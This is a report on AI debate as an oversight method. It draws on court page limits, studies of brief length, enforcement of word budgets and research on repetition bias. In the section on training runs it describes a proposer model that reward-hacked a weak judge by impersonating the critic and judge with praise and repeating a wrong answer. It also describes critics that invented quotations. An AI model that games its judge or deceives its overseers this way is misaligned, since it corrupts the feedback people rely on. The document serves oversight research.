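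In November 2014 the businessman Vincent Tchenguiz sued the accountants Grant Thornton and others, alleging that they had conspired to have him criminally investigated on a false basis. His statement of case ran to 94 pages, and his lawyers hadn't asked for permission to exceed the court's page limit. It opened with a long narrative, under headings such as "The Plot Evolves", and didn't give details of the allegedly false statements until page 61. When the judge, Mr Justice Leggatt, asked about the limit, the most senior of the four lawyers who wrote the document said they had been "conscious" of it at the start but were "no longer conscious" of it by the end. Leggatt struck out the statement of case, refused to allow the cost of drafting it, and gave them 21 days to produce a version of no more than 45 pages.

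Vincent's brother Robert brought a parallel case against Grant Thornton, and a different judge of the same court accepted a much longer claim. Estates Gazette reported that Mr Justice Flaux called Robert's 77-page claim an "absolutely staggering document" but allowed it with "considerable reluctance". Overlong filings continued after Leggatt's order. New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2019) describes a later case in another English court where the parties' statements ran from 63 to 91 pages, although the usual expectation there was also 25.

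International arbitration, in which parties take a dispute to private arbitrators, is more tolerant of length than the English courts. According to Mondaq, long documents are common in complex arbitrations, but they usually include the evidence, the legal argument and an account of what happened. In English courts, much of this comes later, in separate submissions. A 25-page limit on a statement of case therefore doesn't restrict a party's whole argument to 25 pages, and it would be a poor precedent for restricting a whole AI debate to that length.

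### Accuracy, equal treatment and cost

These rules have different purposes, which apply to AI debate to different extents. Accuracy applies directly, because a developer wants the judge to reach the right answer. Equal treatment matters in court partly for its own sake, since each party has a right to a fair hearing. In AI debate, the usual reason to treat both sides equally is that it may improve the verdict. Cost still matters when the judges are people, but a model judge can read another thousand words for very little money. The table is a rough sorting.

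| Court rule | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding prejudicial or misleading evidence | Main reason | Secondary | Minor |
| Excluding needlessly cumulative evidence | Minor | Minor | Main reason |
| Controlling how parties present evidence | Stated aim | Secondary | Stated aim |
| Limiting briefs and statements of case | Secondary | Secondary | Main reason |
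| Dividing hearing time | Secondary | Main reason | Also important |
| Barring new arguments in a reply | Main reason | Also important | Secondary |

The case for barring new arguments in a reply applies almost unchanged to AI debate. If a human or model judge relies on a claim that the other side had no chance to answer, nobody has tested that claim.

Rule 403 covers misleading and cumulative evidence in the same sentence, but courts exclude them for different reasons. *Rule 403 "Balancing"* explains that courts exclude prejudicial, confusing or misleading evidence because jurors may be unable to weigh it rationally, but exclude cumulative evidence to save the court's time. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 403* reflects this distinction in its wording, which refers to the "danger" of prejudice or confusion but to "considerations" of delay and needless repetition. A lawyer who feared that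 jurors would count one fact three times because three witnesses had repeated it could still object that the repetition misled them, but would have to explain how, because repetition alone wouldn't be enough. O'Keefe's suggestion that AI developers borrow from evidence law is therefore better supported for misleading arguments than for repetition.

Limits on briefs and statements of case have some connection with accuracy. JHA's *Important Commercial Court guidance on length of pleadings* reports Leggatt's complaint that the Tchenguiz claim made the important facts hard to identify. A busy judge might stop reading before reaching them. This is almost the opposite of length bias, in which a judge is too impressed by a long text. A word limit could help with both problems, but a developer would need different tests to find out whether it did. The developer could use a padding test for length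 bias, and for hidden facts could check whether the judge still finds a decisive fact after a debater surrounds it with irrelevant material.

Another of Leggatt's reasons was that unnecessary length makes litigation more expensive. A rich party can afford to write and read more than a poor one, so a limit may protect the poorer side from exhaustion as well as save the court's time. Two copies of the same model in a debate don't have this difference in resources.

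### Whether longer briefs win

American judges often warn that long briefs lose. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, wrote that when judges see a lot of words they immediately think "LOSER, LOSER". Sisk and Heise tested this warning on civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 2010 to 2013, when the limit was 14,000 words. They used random samples of cases in which both sides had lawyers and recorded each judge's vote separately, for a total of 816. Appellants won about 34% of these votes.

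Appellants who filed longer briefs tended to succeed more often. Their briefs averaged 10,355 words where the judge voted for them and 8,776 where the judge voted against them. Every appellant who filed a brief under 3,000 words lost. Appellants won nearly 55% of the votes with briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words, and around 45% with briefs of 12,001 to 14,000 words. The relation remained after Sisk and Heise adjusted for the type of legal issue, the stage of the case, the kinds of parties, the lawyers' experience and whether the court heard oral argument. For appellees, brief length had no clear relation to the outcome, except in a separate analysis of published decisions, where those with longer briefs succeeded more often.

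Sisk and Heise think the complexity of the case is a more likely cause of this pattern than length itself. They call it "absurd" to suggest that length could directly cause success, as it would in a human version of length bias. A complicated case gives the lower court more opportunities to make a mistake, and it also takes more words to explain. Their statistical model includes rough signs of complexity, such as whether the court heard oral argument, but it can't measure how many good arguments an appellant had.

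The appellees' figures support this explanation. Their briefs averaged 10,491 words where they lost the vote and 9,752 where they won. Both sides therefore wrote more in the cases that appellants tended to win, as one would expect if those cases were more complicated. Where appellants won, they wrote on average 136 fewer words than appellees, though they should have written more if judges simply favoured the longer brief. Where appellants lost, they wrote 976 fewer words, so the figures don't rule out some benefit from narrowing the gap. The figures are also averages over all the votes, and comparing the two briefs in each case could give a different result.

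Later research has not settled the matter. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* extended the work to three federal appeals courts. It found no evidence that short briefs were more persuasive and called the evidence for long appellants' briefs "provocative". Other work on appellate briefs has found no significant link between overall length and the result. For appellants, Sisk and Heise's figures are strong evidence against the claim that long briefs usually lose. But studies like these can't show what would have happened if the same lawyer had filed a shorter brief in the same case. They also can't show the effect of unlimited length, because the lawyers wrote under a limit.

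The 2016 change offers a better test, because some courts lowered their limit to 13,000 words while the Ninth Circuit kept 14,000. If long briefs help appellants win, those who would have used all 14,000 words should have started doing slightly worse in the courts that lowered the limit. Such a small difference would be hard to detect, and detecting it would not show whether the extra thousand words had misled judges or helped them find real mistakes.

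The study suggests how a limit could do harm even if length has no effect of its own. Appeal courts tend to defer to the lower court, so appellants have to do more to win. Sisk and Heise therefore expect a tighter limit to hurt appellants more than appellees, although both sides' principal briefs have the same cap. They also suspect that it would hurt plaintiffs in particular, because nearly three quarters of the appeals challenged decisions made before trial. A similar problem could arise in AI debate whenever one side's position is harder to explain, as it was for the debater who was right about the unsafe program.

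All of this concerns professional judges reading briefs. Length may affect jurors differently, because they hear a case once, mostly aloud, and don't have to give reasons for their verdict.

### How AI debate differs

American lawyers have a professional duty not to knowingly tell a court something false. They must also disclose a binding precedent that directly hurts their case if their opponent overlooks it. Courts can fine lawyers who break such rules, and professional bodies can end their careers. Many lawyers still stretch the truth, but a court that limits their words can usually assume that they won't fill the space with invented evidence. An AI debater has no such duty unless its training gives it one, and a debater assigned to the wrong answer may be unable to win with true statements. A word limit restricts how much that debater can invent, but it also leaves the honest debater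 less space.

A court can also correct a limit that is too tight. Appeal judges can question the lawyers at a hearing, order further briefs on a point that neither side explained properly, or allow a longer brief. This matters because lawyers can't be sure in advance which point will decide the case, and some write too much to cover every possibility. In many AI protocols, the judge has to give a verdict on a finished exchange and can't ask for a fact that a debater left out to save words. Protocols can be designed to allow such requests. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments could continue the debate for another round if they accepted a slightly lower score, much as a court can ask for more by accepting a delay.

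The biggest difference is that developers can train AI debaters under the word limit. Lawyers also adapt to limits, as the crowded pages of the old 50-page briefs show, but they have much less practice. In Sisk and Heise's sample, the lead lawyers for appellants had appeared in an average of about 30 federal appeals over the previous ten years. A debater can go through thousands of debates in one training run. If debaters win more often by keeping to the word limit while defeating its purpose, training is likely to reinforce that behavior, even if no one intended it.

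Developers can enforce length limits more easily than courts can. Leggatt expected lawyers who knew the rules to keep ignoring them unless judges penalized them, and an English court has to notice a breach and hold a hearing before it can penalize anyone. A program can count every word and cut off the text at the limit before the judge sees it. It can't tell as easily whether a sentence repeats an earlier point or answers the opponent. Human judges find the same distinctions difficult when they apply Rule 403 and when they decide what belongs in a reply.

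## Word budgets

A program can enforce a word budget only after someone decides which words count and what happens when a debater exceeds the limit. Researchers have run AI debates under many different limits, but most treated the limit as a detail of the set-up, so few experiments show how a particular limit affects a debate.

### What the limit covers

Most experiments limit the number of words in each turn. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave each debater up to 150 words in each of three rounds, so the judge read at most 900 words. A consultant had up to 300 words per round, for the same maximum. Debate had beaten consultancy in earlier trials without this control, and it still did with it.

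A limit on the whole debate would be more flexible than a limit on each turn. With 450 words in total, a debater could open with 50 and keep 400 for whichever point turned out to matter, as lawyers can when each side has a fixed total time. But a limit on each turn prevents a debater from saving those 400 words for its last turn, when the other side may have no chance to reply.

Michael and colleagues limited each turn but let the judge choose the number of rounds. The judge's score was

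log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is at 80% gains from another round only if it raises that figure above about 83%. The debaters paid nothing for length, because the researchers feared that a debater who expected to lose would argue badly in order to lose sooner. Leaving the total to the judge had its own cost. In a third of the judges' mistakes, they had stopped too early, before the debaters could answer the reasoning behind the verdict.

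The unit used to measure length can create loopholes. A program that splits text at spaces counts t³−Et²+(8−E)t−1=0 as one word, but as eleven if there are spaces around the signs. Michael and colleagues counted characters, which closes that loophole but makes long words use more of the budget than short ones. Developers often count tokens, the fragments into which a language model divides text, because the cost of running the model depends on them. Common English words usually take one token each, while formulas, rare names and words in many other languages take more. A token limit therefore leaves less room for a technical argument than for a plain one.

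Michael and colleagues set a separate limit on quotations. In their experiments, a 750-character turn could include up to 250 characters of exact quotation from the story, which the judge saw highlighted as genuine. Together, the two debaters could reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round. Without the quotation limit, they could have pasted in the whole story, and the experiment would no longer have tested a judge who hadn't read it.

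A developer who only wants correct verdicts has reason to allow more quotation. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. A program checked each quotation against the story. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words. A single limit on all text restricts checked quotations as tightly as arguments. Exempting quotations completely would let a debater overwhelm the judge with genuine but irrelevant passages, so a separate limit for quotations seems better.

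Word limits in debate experiments usually don't count hidden reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, debaters think in private and the judge sees only their arguments. This fits the purpose of the limit, which is to restrict the text that can sway the judge. Limiting private reasoning would make the arguments worse without making them shorter, though it could make the debate fairer if the debaters were different systems and one could think for much longer.

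### Enforcing it

There are four common ways to enforce a limit, and two of them still let the judge read the extra words.

| Method | What the judge reads when a draft is too long | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The whole draft | The debater may not comply |
| Resampling | A new draft of acceptable length | Extra computation |
| Truncation | The draft up to the limit | The cut may remove the conclusion |
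| Reward penalty | The whole draft | Writing too much may still pay |

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) set a word limit in the prompt but did not enforce it, as they explain in an appendix. They told their debaters that an argument could have at most 100 words, including quotations, and that this was "a hard word limit". They also report an output limit of 500 characters, roughly 80 to 90 words, which may have kept the turns short anyway. The lack of enforcement matters little for their results, since they were testing whether some randomness in the debate helps the judge.

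*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also set the word limit in the prompt. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, because longer turns might have lost the human judges' attention. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. About 600 words of debate can therefore be enough to correct a fair number of mistakes, though the researchers did not try other lengths.

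Telling a model how many words to write works only if the model can follow the instruction. When Khan and colleagues asked for a given number of words, the lengths centred on the target but varied widely, and Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. In one version of their debates, a second model suggested improvements to each argument. When given five suggestions, the debater tried to include them all and ignored its word limit, so the researchers cut the number to two. In the Guardian summaries, more recent models also missed their targets.

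Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and resampled any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150, so the judge never saw an overlong argument or one that stopped mid-sentence. In training, however, a debater learns nothing from rejected drafts unless they also affect its reward, and the developer might have to keep paying for unused drafts.

The researchers had good reason to be strict about length. In a tournament with six debaters, they asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and calculated Elo ratings, which estimate skill from wins and losses, as in chess. Longer arguments earned higher ratings. They have room for more evidence, so length bias may not explain the whole rise, but the researchers concluded that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured length even when the arguments were worse. In their earlier work, revising arguments in response to criticism had made them win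 more often but had also made them longer, so the researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible. A word limit can be worth having just to separate these two effects.

Human judges seem to have been less sensitive to length. One of Khan and colleagues' trials compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. People judged between 86% and 92% of debates correctly across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, including that one, which suggests that length made no great difference. In a questionnaire before that trial, nine of 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. A tight word limit may therefore make judging harder for people without removing much bias.

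### A limit during training

All of these experiments used debaters that didn't learn from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tested word limits during training.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge never changed, so the debaters could keep exploiting any weakness it had. A developer using last year's model to train this year's would be in a similar position.

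The proposer and critic both reason in private before writing, and the judge sees only what they write. The judge votes eight times, and the votes decide how the proposer and critic split the reward. With a single vote, a solution that convinces the judge 60% of the time would often earn the same reward as one that convinces it 90% of the time. Eight votes make the difference easier to detect. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and no longer needs the critic.

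The word limit applied to the critic's visible text, and was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The researchers stated it in the prompt and also deducted a penalty in proportion to the excess. If the critic wins v of the eight votes with w words, and the limit is L, its reward is

v/8 − c × max(0, w − L),

where c is the cost of each extra word.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the limit is 150 words, each vote adds 0.125 to a critic's score, and each word over the limit lowers the score by 0.005. A critic that wins six votes with 180 words gains 0.75 for the votes and loses 30 × 0.005 = 0.15, which leaves 0.60. The extra 30 words raise the score only if they win more than 1.2 additional votes on average, or at least two in any single debate.

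This is called a soft penalty because a critic may exceed the limit if it accepts the deduction. How far it can exceed the limit and still gain depends on how many votes a critique within the limit would win. If the short critique would win six votes, only two remain, worth 0.25, so an excess of 50 words or more can't raise the critic's score. If it would win no votes, an excess of almost 200 words could raise the score, provided the longer critique won over the whole panel. The penalty therefore leaves the most room for extra length when a critic's short case fails. The formula doesn't distinguish between critics who need that room to explain a subtle error and critics who have found nothing and need it to mislead the judge.

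The effect of a soft limit also depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.001 per word, the penalty for 100 extra words would be worth less than one vote, and a critic facing a judge with a strong length bias would probably ignore the limit. At 0.125 per word, the penalty for each extra word would equal a full vote, and the soft limit would be nearly a hard one.

### What happened to the judge

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that correct and incorrect solutions earned nearly the same reward, so the proposer had little incentive to solve the problem.

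To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

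The next table shows three invented judges, each of which reviews 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 | 10 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 69 | 25 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Hacked by the critic | 10 | 1 | 39% | 0.16 |

The second judge would look acceptable on accuracy alone, because a judge that accepted every solution would be right 70% of the time. MCC, by contrast, drops sharply if the judge becomes either too ready to accept solutions or too ready to reject them.

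The main comparison was between debate with a limited critic and a single-player baseline, in which the judge sees the proposer's solution but no critique. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. With a limited critic, MCC held steady for much longer.

At its peak, the proposer trained by debate solved 74.7% of the problems set aside for testing, and the baseline solved 72.6%. Training directly on the true answers, which needs no judge, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more important difference came after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy declined with further training while accuracy under debate stayed close to its best. This matters because a developer who lacks the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

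In one late solution from the baseline, the proposer gave the wrong answer, 128, to a counting problem. It then added approving remarks in the names of the critic and the judge, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win.", and repeated the answer many times. The judge accepted the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained such impersonation. The proposer didn't develop this habit in the debate runs, although its solutions had no length limit. The critic apparently kept the proposer from doing so, and the word limit restrained the critic.

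### What the training runs leave open

The main result compares a limited critic with no critic. Only the preliminary runs compare a limited critic with an unlimited one, and Kenton and colleagues describe those runs briefly and don't include them in their main results. The effect they describe is so large that chance seems unlikely to explain it, but we can't tell from the runs how much of the later success came from the limit rather than from other changes to the set-up.

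The results provide little evidence about which word limit is best. The debate figure pools four runs, one for each of the three limits and a fourth with a different prompt for the critic. The researchers checked that the runs with different limits developed similarly and reached similar peaks, but with only one run per limit, a modest difference between 50 and 150 words could easily go unnoticed. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held. For this judge, problems may begin not far above 150 words, but the researchers did no runs at 200 or 300 words to confirm this.

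Only the critic had a word limit in this study. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a solution has to include the working and a critic may need to name only one bad step, but it means the study can't support a rule of equal budgets. In a separate experiment without a critic, the researchers made the proposer write numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. This is a reason to be cautious about restricting proposers, but the experiment changed the layout as well as the length, and it limited the length of each step, not of the whole solution.

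The researchers worry that a word limit leaves too little room to explain a subtle error, and this problem is probably worse outside competition mathematics. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer was looking for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that one of its quantities could reach a certain boundary. The critic needed about 70 words to point out that the quantity could never reach it, and the judge agreed after a long check. A fault in a large program, or in the conclusions of a research report, may depend on several facts in different places, so a limit that works for competition problems could be far too tight.

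A better judge might not need a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a small model from 2025, and some tests of frontier judges find little or no length bias. But those tests used texts that nobody had optimized to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. If they are right, a judge that passes a padding test before training could still reward padding during training.

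### Claims that are quick to make and slow to refute

Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. With a word budget, the refutation must also be short enough to fit. Critics can fairly object that equal budgets give liars an advantage, because some false claims take one line to state and a paragraph to answer.

Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and a full refutation takes 60. The table shows what each side can do in one turn if the dishonest side only makes false claims and the honest side only refutes them.

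| Words per side | False claims | Full refutations | Claims left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 300 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 600 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

When both sides have the same word budget, raising it doesn't help the honest side catch up. At least three quarters of its opponent's claims go unanswered at every length, and the number of unanswered claims grows with the budget. A smaller budget leaves fewer claims unanswered, until it is too short for even one refutation. Removing the budget would let the honest side answer every claim, but it would have to write four words for each of its opponent's, and the judge would have to read them all.

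How much this matters depends on how the judge treats unanswered claims. If the judge counts each one as a point won, the honest side loses badly. Under Irving and colleagues' rule that refuting one point is enough to win, 150 words are plenty, because the honest side can pick the most obviously false claim and use the whole turn to refute it.

A debater can also make its opponent do the explaining. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob points to one half of the range and Alice has to break down her count, so he never has to prove that her total is wrong. Challenging a claim this way takes fewer words than defending it, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. This works only if the debate has enough turns. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post about what AI researchers could learn from debating competitions, a former competitive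 debater makes a related point. Speakers in competitions have to present their whole case at the start, whereas the theoretical proposals for AI debate let the two sides explore an argument branch by branch. The objection to equal budgets is strongest when debaters present complete cases and the exchange ends soon afterwards.

Khan and colleagues' results are evidence against a general advantage for lies. Both debaters had the same word limit, and they were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, by a margin that grew as they became more skilled. But they could quote the story, and one checked line can refute a false claim about a plot, while false claims in most subjects are harder to refute.

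Their analysis of mistakes by human judges also suggests that lack of space was not the main problem. In 67% of the debates that people misjudged, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, it had failed to answer its opponent adequately, and some debates had both faults. Better quotations would have taken no more words. The word limit may have caused some of the inadequate answers, but poor debating may equally have caused them.

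Kenton and colleagues found stronger support for the objection when they weakened the judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which left it unable to solve most problems alone. The critic, still under a word limit, began inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. A bluff like this takes one sentence, so no practical word limit would exclude it. The proposer had no chance to expose the bluff in these debates, and a version with a third turn worked better.

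The stronger judge could sometimes refute false claims itself. In one transcript, the proposer correctly solves a logarithm problem, and the critic claims in a short paragraph that the solution contradicts itself in a special case. The judge works through the algebra and dismisses the claim. The honest side didn't have to use any of its words on a refutation, because the judge had the ability and the space to check. A developer who limits the debaters' words should therefore be cautious about also limiting the judge's reasoning.

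A long exchange may add little on some tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first stance. If so, a budget that cuts off later argument would lose little of that benefit. But they measured only how well the judge labelled answers and did not train on those labels, and debate did not help in two of their five model pairings.

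Longer turns also wouldn't help a debater refute what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps containing a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is wrong, but extra words would only give it more room to express doubt, because it can't show where the mistake is.

### Giving one side more room

A developer could respond by giving more words to the side that has to refute, but it is hard to know in advance which side that is. The critic has to refute a wrong solution, but the proposer has to refute the critic if the solution is correct and the critic invents an error. Extra words for critics would help in the first case and do harm in the second. If the judge has a length bias, the extra words would also give critics a small advantage in every debate, which the developer could measure with a padding test.

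Courts also set length limits according to each document's purpose, but they can allow a longer one when a case needs it. An AI protocol could allow extra space in exchange for reward. A comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a 2020 proposal in which either debater can give up part of its reward for another round. If both want another round, a random draw decides which of them gives up the reward. A debater that faces an outrageous claim should be willing to do so, because exposing the claim will win back more reward than it gave up.

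This resembles the soft penalty, but has the advantage of letting the opponent reply to whatever the debater adds. Under the soft penalty, a critic gets extra words only for itself. A dishonest debater could still accept a penalty for another round if it expected to mislead the judge again, but its opponent would also get to answer.

### Denser prose

A word limit restricts how many words a debater uses, but not how much they pack into them. American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, shows how people respond to a time limit. Opening speeches in school debates last eight minutes, and many speakers read them at about 300 words a minute, a practice known as spreading. This is roughly twice the speed of ordinary speech, so a speech can hold 2,400 words instead of 1,200. Both sides have equal time, but a team that speaks normally can't answer everything a fast team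 says, so it has to speed up too. One former debater wrote in a comment that speakers do this because judges reward it.

The post asks whether AI debaters with a token limit would likewise adopt "more efficient, inhuman language". They could leave out articles, replace phrases with symbols, or invent abbreviations. Two copies of the same model might understand such shorthand easily, and a judge from the same model family might too, but people would find it harder. Kenton and colleagues expect people to audit the results of debates and improve the rules even if models judge most debates, and auditors can't do that if they can't read the transcripts.

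A weaker judge offers some protection, because an argument it can't follow shouldn't persuade it. The protection fails if the judge treats difficult text as a sign of expertise.

So far the critics in Kenton and colleagues' runs have used a cruder method, writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Capital letters make a sentence more forceful without making it longer. A program can remove bold type and capitals before the judge reads the critique, but it can't easily remove exaggeration.

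Compression would be easy to detect. A developer could track average word length and the share of symbols during training, and regularly ask someone outside the project to restate a critique in ordinary English. If these readers failed more often over time, the limit would probably be too tight. Omitting words helps the critic more under a tight limit, since leaving out ten articles frees a fifth of a 50-word budget but only a fifteenth of a 150-word budget.

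## Excluding repeated points

A word budget limits how much a debater can repeat itself, but a debater with 150 words can still make the same claim three times in different words. Under an exclusion rule, a screener would remove the second and third versions before the judge saw them. The rule is useful only if repetition persuades judges, and whether it does depends a good deal on who or what the judge is.

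### Repetition and people

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements that they probably can't verify, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones, which is a small effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), participants saw trivia statements up to 27 times and rated them as truer the more often they had seen them.

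Rewording a repeated statement doesn't seem to weaken the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats, though only 16 of their 366 estimates involved rewording and the difference isn't statistically significant. A screener that removed only exact repeats would probably leave much of the effect in place.

The effect may be weaker in a debate than in these experiments, because a debate judge is supposed to assess each claim when it first appears. When participants had to judge whether each statement was true on first reading it, the effect was 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead.

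An opinion can also seem more widely shared when one person repeats it. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), students read comments in favour of preserving open land, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Students who read one comment guessed that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed. Those who read three comments from three homeowners guessed 72%, and those who read the same three comments from one homeowner guessed 66%. The pattern was the same among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

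Weaver and colleagues conclude that one person repeating an opinion three times is on average 90% as influential as three people. They appear to have calculated that figure from the ratings themselves, which are already high after a single comment. In this study, ratings rose 9 points above the single-comment level when one homeowner repeated an opinion and 15 points when three homeowners expressed it, so repetition had about 60% of the effect. The students were estimating how popular an opinion was, not whether it was true.

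### Repetition and models

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested the illusory truth effect on 1,000 people and on GPT-3, then a leading model. Both first rated statements for qualities such as how interesting they were, and later rated some of the same statements for truth. Both gave higher truth ratings to statements they had seen before, except when the first rating was also for truth.

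The effect depended on the model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), four small models acted as social media users scrolling through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

| Model | Change in truth rating from repetition | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
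| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Bouleimen and colleagues attribute the rise in Gemma's truth ratings to the illusory truth effect, because those ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute the rise in Qwen's ratings to a general preference for familiar statements. A debater gains from repeating a point in either case.

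*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a task closer to judging a case than rating a post is. It gave four models news reports and asked whether a claim was true. The claims in the table were false and concerned invented people, so the models had little besides the reports to judge them by. The percentages show how often each model accepted the claim.

| Judge | One report | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies from three outlets |
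|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

A debater that repeats itself is most like a single outlet printing the same report three times. Of these judges, that repetition was clearly persuasive only to phi4. Copies that seemed to come from different places were much more persuasive to both Llama 3.2 and phi4, so a debater would probably gain more by citing three newspapers' reports of one study than by describing the study repeatedly. More copies didn't always help. With ten copies from different outlets, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4.

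Some larger models distinguish better between repetition and new evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how far different additions shifted a model's choice between two conflicting accounts. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report shifted 2.0% of choices, and having a second speaker pass on the same report shifted 5.7%. When the second speaker had a separate source, the shift was 58.7 percentage points. But this ability can depend on how the evidence is arranged. A separate source shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in this test but only 0.7 points in another.

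### What makes a point cumulative

To state exactly when a point adds nothing new, let H be the disputed claim, E everything the judge has received so far, and c the new passage. For a judge who reasons perfectly, c is cumulative when

P(c | H, E) = P(c | not H, E),

that is, when the judge would be equally likely to receive the passage whether H was true or false. A debater can repeat itself as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, so the repetition tells the judge nothing. A second witness who saw the event separately is more likely to report it if it happened. That witness offers independent corroboration, even if the words are identical to the first witness's.

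The formula is too strict for real judges. A perfect reasoner would find every step of a mathematical proof cumulative, because the axioms already imply the theorem, but a real judge needs the steps. For AI debate, it is more practical to call a passage cumulative if it gives the judge no new evidence, reasoning or answer to an objection. This is narrower than the courtroom meaning, which also covers testimony from a fourth independent witness that adds very little.

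Evidence can also be partly new. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns medical claims, distinguishes exact repeats, new publications about a study the judge has already seen, and independent studies. A new publication about the same study may add relevant detail, such as results for older patients, but it isn't a second study. An independent study corroborates a claim only if its result applies to the claim and supports it.

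### The cost of counting twice

Suppose a judge starts at even odds on a claim and receives one item of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second independent item of the same strength triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the debater instead restates the first item, the judge should stay at 75%. A judge who counts it twice reaches 90%, and a judge who counts it three times reaches 27 to 1, or 96%.

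Counting a repeated item twice can change who wins. Suppose the other side has one item that is four times likelier if the claim is false. The correct odds are then 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the claim is true, so the other side should win. If the first side states its item twice and the judge counts both, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%, and the wrong side wins. If both sides state their items twice and the judge counts every statement, the odds are 9 to 16, or 36%, so the judge is overconfident but still picks the right side.

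A screener that removes only one side's repetition could therefore do more harm than using no screener. In the last example, removing only the correct side's repeat would bring the odds back to 9 to 4.

Evidence that is only partly new is harder to handle. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much it should count. In their main set-up, each report is correct 65% of the time, and reports from the same source tend to be right or wrong together. The next table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source should count. The last column converts the weights into the probability a judge starting at even odds should reach.

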